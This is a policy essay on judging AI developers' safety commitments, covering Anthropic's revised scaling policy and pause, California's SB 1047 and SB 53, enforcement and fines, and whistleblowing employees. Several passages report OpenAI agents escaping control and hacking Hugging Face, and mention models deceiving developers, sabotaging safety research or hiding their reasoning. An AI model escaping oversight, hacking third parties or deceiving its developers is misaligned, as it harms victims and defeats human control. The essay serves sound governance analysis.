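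Only insiders could have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its policy. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but this consultation doesn't give the trust a veto. California's fight over SB 1047 and SB 53 raised the question of whether a state can hold a developer to its own published framework.

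### A threshold met, and a pause without a promise

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company had to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it. Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

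Under the old promise, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before training or deploying models that crossed a threshold of this kind. Under version 3.4, it plans more security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave, with an outside review of the results. It lists protecting its models against the best-resourced attackers among the measures it recommends to the industry but can't promise alone. Because the definitions changed between versions, it isn't certain that the old policy would have forced a pause in November, but the company would at least have had to consider one much more directly.

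Anthropic paused anyway in late November, within two weeks of its stock-market debut. It stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

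This is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than anything in version 3.4. Six weeks is a significant loss when rivals are a few months apart, and no published rule required Anthropic to pause. But a company that cared only about money might also want six weeks to repair 18,000 security flaws before thieves found them. Anthropic also chose how long the delay would last. Amodei said the company had raised the standards it must meet before the next training run. If Anthropic gave officials those standards in writing before January, they could find out whether training resumed because the company had met the standards or because the six weeks were up.

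Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, so the promise takes effect only if Anthropic changes its own mind. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time that it couldn't build AI safely.

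### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers also started with firmer language. Karnofsky's primer quotes OpenAI's early framework, which allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The top level of the scale was "critical". Google DeepMind said that if safeguards weren't ready, it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so even this early wording gave it a way to continue. Google DeepMind also left the safeguards for each danger level to be decided case by case.

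Both companies later added provisions about rivals to their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says more loosely that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a comparable exception in a footnote.

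OpenAI's clause is the easiest for an outsider to check, because its safeguards stay in place until a rival does something visible, and OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing them. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify an event or require an announcement. Anthropic's version 3.4 reverses OpenAI's default, because the duty to delay starts only when the company has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell, and in those cases it has no duty to delay.

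### Are conditional promises more honest?

A conditional promise can be easier to believe, because the company isn't claiming it would accept ruin. Suppose two developers are racing. If neither pauses, each gets 0. If both pause, each gets 20, because the lower risk is worth more to them than the lost sales. If only one pauses, it loses 80 and the other gains 50.

A developer that has promised to pause whatever its rival does will be tempted to break the promise if the rival keeps racing, because pausing would leave it 80 worse off. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 160 to deter it. If the developer has instead promised to pause only if its rival does, cheating when the rival pauses earns it 50 instead of 20, a gain of 30, so a penalty above 60 is enough. A government that can't impose large penalties should therefore prefer the conditional promise.

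The advantage depends on outsiders being able to check the condition. If a developer can falsely claim that its rival never really paused, and is caught only one time in five, the necessary penalty rises from 60 to 150. Secret research makes this worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that might agree to slow down, cheating becomes more tempting the longer it stays hidden.

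Two developers can also both keep their conditional promises and never pause, if each is waiting for proof that the other has stopped. For a pause to happen, one of them has to stop first, or an outside body has to tell both when to stop.

I think version 3.4 is more honest than the promise it replaced, because it says that Anthropic might not pause alone, which officials needed to know. But it is also easier to escape, because Anthropic itself judges both its rivals' safety and its own lead. An independent evaluator with access to several developers could make those judgements instead, and a sincere company would lose little by agreeing to that.

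### Four questions to ask of any safety framework

An official can learn a good deal from a safety framework without understanding a single test.

| Question | Answer in Anthropic's version 3.4 | A stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold? | Anthropic does, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk assessment | An outside body with access to the evidence |
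| Who may change the text? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, with the trust's consent |
| How much notice must the company give? | None, since it may publish a change on the day it takes effect | Several months for any change that weakens a promise |
| What happens after a breach? | An internal investigation, with public notice optional | Compulsory public notice and a penalty |

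When a measurement is close to a threshold, it can matter who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, even if everyone is acting in good faith. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that research was speeding up by less than a factor of two, so the company had not met its threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

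Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Anthropic decides which models count as highly capable. The trust can also request a review of any report, though that review may be private. The board and the trust provide a real check when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar dangers, because both must approve it.

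Officials should read changes to definitions as closely as changes to promises. Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic declared this narrower threshold met four months later, which makes the change look less convenient for the company. More changes are likely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on how fast its research should go.

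Advance notice lets outsiders object while they can still influence the decision. If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a proposal three months earlier, legislators could have asked in November 2025 what it expected would make the old promise too hard to keep.

Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice". An official could ask the company to change "may" to "will", since a developer that expects to keep its promises would give up very little by agreeing.

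## California's fight over SB 1047 and SB 53

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. California legislators tried twice to make developers' safety promises enforceable, with bills written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much weaker one, SB 53, a year later. Both bills applied equally to the leading American developers, so a company couldn't object that it would be holding back alone.

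According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), SB 1047 had two main parts. Developers would have submitted plans for testing their largest models and reducing the dangers, and they would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), a staff analysis of the second bill, adds that SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a dangerous model down completely.

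### What the developers had said and what they asked for

All four of the companies below had spoken in favour of some government role in AI before the first bill came up.

| Developer | Earlier public position | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models | Opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules | Asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a federal testing agreement |
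| Anthropic | Advocated regulation and published its own safety framework | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it |
| Google | Its chief executive wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate | Opposed it | Belongs to a trade group that opposed the bill unless amended |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards | Opposed it, warning of harm to openly released models | Belongs to the same trade group, and called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it |

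The contrast is sharpest for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 even though the federal licence it had supported would have been stricter than anything in the bill. These positions can be consistent, since a developer may prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But Congress wasn't close to passing a licensing law in 2024, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no rule for the time being. A legislator who hears this argument can ask the company which federal bill it supports and whether it would accept the state bill's duties in federal law.

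OpenAI's request on SB 53 was more specific, and one provision of the final law resembles a small part of it. The state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. This resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI's letter had any effect. Anthropic also told the committee that federal rules would be ideal, but added that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

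Anthropic bargained over SB 1047, asking legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had happened. Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 to largely meet both requests, and the company's position softened within days. Its objections were apparently real, in the sense that meeting them changed its position, but meeting them also weakened the bill.

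### What legislators took out of SB 53

Legislators narrowed SB 53 in September 2025 to answer its opponents, after the bill had passed the Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0. The binding condition helps to show what the changes did. Under this condition, a promise holds when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking it.

| Change to SB 53 | Effect |
|---|---|
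| Dropped independent audits, due to begin in 2030 | Lowers the chance of being caught |
| Moved risk assessments of internally used models from public reports to confidential summaries | Lowers the chance that outsiders notice a breach |
| Removed contractors from the whistleblower protections | Leaves fewer protected people who could report one |
| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | Lowers the penalty by nine-tenths |
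| Exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith | Makes a penalty less likely |
| Raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million | Covers fewer companies |

The committee's analysis doesn't attribute these changes to particular companies. The most detailed objections in it come from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Google and Meta belong to the CCIA. Even after the cut, the groups called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents.

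A trade group's letter is poor evidence of any one member's position. A company can benefit from the letter while telling officials that it never asked for what the group requested. Legislators can instead send each member the group's list of requests and ask which ones it supports.

### When opposition is a bad sign

There were respectable reasons to oppose SB 1047. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment limited it to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the computing power used in training was becoming a poor guide to danger. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell outside the bill. Newsom similarly argued in his veto message that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones the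 bill covered.

A developer committed to safety might therefore have opposed the bill because it thought the bill was badly targeted. Suppose half of all developers are committed to safety, and 50 percent of them would oppose a bill like this, compared with 90 percent of the others. An official who sees a company oppose the bill should then lower the estimated probability that the company is committed from 50 percent to 36 percent, a modest change.

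A company's response to amendments can matter more than its initial opposition. Suppose legislators fix the problem the company complained about, and 10 percent of committed opponents still oppose the bill, compared with 70 percent of uncommitted ones. The estimated chance that a company still opposing the bill is committed then falls to about 7 percent. These percentages are invented, but an official should worry far more about a company that finds a new objection each time legislators meet the last one than about a company that opposed the first draft.

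Policymakers can also learn about a company's intentions from the changes it seeks to a bill. A developer that intends to comply may fairly ask for simpler forms or for time to correct a late filing. It has less reason to want audits removed, since it would expect to pass them. If a company praises outside scrutiny at a hearing and then works to delete the audit clause, officials can see the contradiction without technical knowledge.

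Supporting a bill can also require little of a developer. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so the law added little to what it was already doing. Anthropic also warned that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to scale back their safety programmes to compete. Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

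### Political spending

The companies and their investors have since spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own fund for California the same month. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

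One hundred million dollars is a hundred times the maximum fine under SB 53. The donors can hardly have been thinking mainly of those fines, so they presumably expected later laws to cost them much more. Their spending shows how much they care about the outcome, but not why. Someone who sincerely believes that state laws would put China ahead in AI would spend the money as readily as someone who wants no rules at all. Brockman's donations were also his own, not OpenAI's, although officials can reasonably ask the company whether it shares his aims.

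The candidates a fund attacks reveal more about its intentions than the total it spends. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. That choice is consistent with a preference for national rules, but the evidence would be stronger if the fund also supported members of Congress who had written strict national rules.

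Anthropic's donation supports rules that would bind Anthropic, which counts in its favour. Policymakers should give it only limited credit, because market leaders can have commercial reasons to want rules and the donation doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

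SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no standard for any of them, so a company could meet the duty on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

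The company must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, even to weaken a promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

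Large developers also send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models the companies must give. It suggests they report, among other things, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An official could compare these answers from one quarter to the next.

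Much of what the state learns will stay out of public view. Incident reports and internal assessments are exempt from public records requests, and the emergency office's annual report, due from January 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. Legislators will learn from it how many incidents happened but not which companies had them, so they can't use it to track any one developer's record. The office and the Attorney General may send individual reports to the Legislature, and legislators who want to judge a particular company will need to ask for them. Developers must also keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid something embarrassing.

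Under SB 53, large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a false statement about safety, or breaking their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller companies that train frontier models also have duties under the law, but it sets no fine for ignoring them.

### The largest breach a fine could deter

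If detection is certain, a fine deters any breach that is worth less to the company than the fine. Under SB 53, that means breaches worth up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the state can fine.

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties for providers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The table's European example is a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, and its SB 1047 example is a model that cost $100 million in computing power.

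| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if detection is certain | If the chance of detection is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first offence | 10 percent of the computing cost | $10 million | $2 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover | €600 million | €120 million |

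Suppose a developer could gain 100 million by skipping its promised tests and launching ahead of a rival. The European fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 17 percent. To deter it, California would have to prove 100 separate violations, even if the developer were certain to be caught. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. A court might count each missing safeguard as one, but a framework is unlikely to contain 100 safeguards that a company could skip in a single launch.

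SB 1047's fines would have grown with the size of the model, and repeat offenders could have paid up to 30 percent of the model's computing cost. But the fines would have applied only once a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 sets smaller fines but lets the state act on a broken promise before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. In both states, bargaining reduced the maximum fine by 90% but left the duty to publish a framework in place.

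### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with this release. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

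OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked that ability, based on its tests and the judgment of its in-house experts. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

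An outsider can't settle whether the model was autonomous enough. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, and it published its clarification with the launch that the sentence might have delayed. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and officials could sensibly read safety frameworks the same way. They could also ask for internal documents from before the model existed. If OpenAI's staff had always understood the rule narrowly, those documents should show it.

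The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court itself, because the law reserves that power for the Attorney General.

The state did sue OpenAI nine months later, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta first subpoenaed the company as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered his office's "detailed questions" by the time he sued on 16 November. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with him and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer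 has identified.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the bill was narrowed in 2025. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escapes and hacks a company without hurting anyone, that counts only if the agent deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

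The older laws may also offer a stronger remedy. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unlike a $1 million fine, the amount forfeited would grow with the profits. Forfeiture still isn't enough on its own to deter a breach when detection is uncertain. A company that makes $100 from a breach, and has a 50 percent chance of being caught and having to return it, can expect to keep $50 on average.

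The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that the company, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require documents and information from a provider, test a model itself and, if necessary, order restrictions or a withdrawal from the market. A request for information is the mildest of these steps and doesn't imply that a company has broken a rule. It still helps policymakers judge intentions, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. That makes the answer more believable than a blog post on the same subject.

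### Do enforceable promises become smaller?

Critics of laws like SB 53 object that companies will promise less once a state can punish them for breaking their promises. The law lets each developer write its own framework, so a vague framework is the safest legally. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum the law requires as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", being honest about it and changing it as needed.

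The fine alone gives a company little reason to be vague. If a developer thought it had a 10 percent chance of accidentally breaking a specific promise, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The risk of a larger lawsuit is a stronger reason for vagueness. In his complaint, Bonta treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as deceptive, and company lawyers who read it will see that a precise assurance can be used as evidence.

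The frameworks became looser around the time the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In December 2025 it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which left its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets a company keep its ambitions in one document and its enforceable duties in another, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both. In February, OpenAI interpreted its own safeguards narrowly, which had a similar effect without any change to its framework.

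But the companies began loosening their safety policies before SB 53 became law. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024, and OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill. Competition explains those changes and could also explain the later ones. Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation, and it would be odd for a company trying to escape regulation to complain about the lack of it. The objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

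Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that falls mainly on the second company can make the product less safe, because the first does less safety work and leaves the second to make up the difference. The effect disappears when the standard applies only to the first company, as SB 53 does. The model also has the regulator set the standard, whereas California lets the developer choose it.

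The law could set a minimum for the most important promises, such as finishing certain tests before release, so that a company couldn't reduce its legal risk by leaving them out. Developers could still promise more than the minimum, and a sincere developer might want the extra promises to be enforceable so that officials would believe them.

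## Employees who speak out

A fine like SB 53's deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover the breach, and the developer's own employees are best placed to discover it. An engineer can understand a test result that a legislator might not, and she may know whether her managers read it before the launch. She can also lose her job or her shares by speaking out, and that risk helps officials judge whether she is sincere, even when they can't follow the technical details.

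### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

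Agreements like this make it harder to learn anything from former employees' silence. Suppose ten people leave a developer in a year and five of them are seriously worried about safety. If all ten are free to talk and four of the worried ones do, only one of the six who stay silent is worried, so their silence is mildly reassuring. If the agreement keeps all ten quiet, half of those who stay silent are worried, and an official who didn't know about the agreement would be wrongly reassured.

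Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox article. It told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A contributor to *OpenAI fallout*, a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed out that "most" might leave out some prominent safety researchers, who would be unable to say that they were still bound.

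Sam Altman said the clause should never have been in any document and that he hadn't known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* sets this apology beside Vox's later report that his signature was on documents giving OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have been careless and signed them without reading closely, but somebody at the company still chose to use people's earnings to keep them quiet. OpenAI's retreat reveals little about its intentions, because by then the clause was hurting the company more than the criticism it prevented would have.

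### Sincere but possibly wrong

Kokotajlo's refusal passes Spence's test well. An employee who didn't believe his own warnings would be unlikely to risk $2 million to make them, unless he expected fame or a new career to be worth as much. Kokotajlo kept the equity in the end, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss was about $1 million.

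The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that his warnings were correct than that he was sincere. Suppose an official gives a critic a 50 percent chance of being sincere, and expects sincere critics to be right 60 percent of the time and insincere ones 30 percent. The critic's claim then has a 45 percent chance of being true. If a large sacrifice raises the chance that the critic is sincere to 95 percent, the chance that the claim is true rises only to about 59 percent. No sacrifice could raise it above 60 percent, because that is how often sincere critics are right. To be more confident than that, the official needs evidence about the claim itself, such as a document or a witness from another team.

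### From 13 signatures to more than 1,100

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) notes that the eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

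The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism about risks
- an anonymous process for raising concerns
- a culture that lets employees criticise the company to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

A developer could fairly object to the last of these, because a leak might help thieves and the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. Good reasons for rejecting the first are much harder to find.

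The next big letter had far more signatories, and they risked far less. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

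An Anthropic engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that his chief executive has signed. OpenAI also put out a sympathetic statement saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wanted tools for a possible slowdown, not an immediate one. The 1,134 signatures do show that concern isn't confined to people who quit, but many signatories share an employer, so officials shouldn't count each one as an independent expert.

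TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed earlier in the year. They urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI is used, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused. This letter was more awkward to sign because it asked the employees' own companies to turn down a customer.

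### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees' shares start to vest after six months. The value of what he gave up isn't public, but his first shares would have vested in November, the month in which investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. He could have waited two months and made the same speech, so the timing is some evidence that he was sincere. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic suffered, but he attacked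 OpenAI just as hard.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he worried about what pressure to race would do later. For an official judging Anthropic's intentions, this observation is more useful than his prediction that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in a position to see how Anthropic behaved, at least for four months and from one team, and he had little reason to invent an observation that weakens his own case.

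Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue their intended goals, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for controlling AI far more capable than people. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

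### Sworn answers in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, along with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

Officials can infer little from the companies' attendance. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody even after a subpoena. Kokotajlo had little left to lose by testifying, but his refusal in 2024 is still a reason to think him sincere. His inside knowledge of OpenAI, however, was more than two years old.

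The company representatives testified under oath, which should make a false answer riskier for them than a false blog post. When Menin asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable. Menin called that "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's answer was probably honest, and an oath does little to improve a guess about the future. An oath helps more with questions whose answers are in the company's files, such as when OpenAI first saw signs that its agents had escaped.

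Councillors also asked Dwyer about researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. She said she hadn't been involved in the decision, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). A company can limit what it reveals under oath by sending a witness who wasn't involved in a decision, so legislators should ask to hear from the person who made it.

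### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Wall Street Journal reporting reprinted by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI's security team examined their phones while looking for a leak about the design of the company's models. The team found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. Korbak's job included working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been arguing for an industry agreement against designs that hide a model's reasoning from people.

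All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, its research leaders said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their full statement, which refers to a breach beyond anything in the researchers' public letter but doesn't describe it. The leaders also agreed with the letter's call to keep models open to monitoring, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is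 normal but would also suit a company that had fired people for causing trouble.

An official could learn more by asking how OpenAI treated other employees, some of whom its investigators also interviewed. The company's explanation would look weak if employees who had never criticised it had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, and much stronger if it had fired such employees for the same conduct. OpenAI could answer confidentially, without naming anyone.

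Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If he is right, silence from OpenAI's employees should reassure officials less.

### How much each of them risked

| Who spoke | What they risked by speaking | What they could know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Nearly $2 million in vested equity | OpenAI until 2024 |
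| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, July 2026 | Little, since some of their bosses agreed | Current work at several developers |
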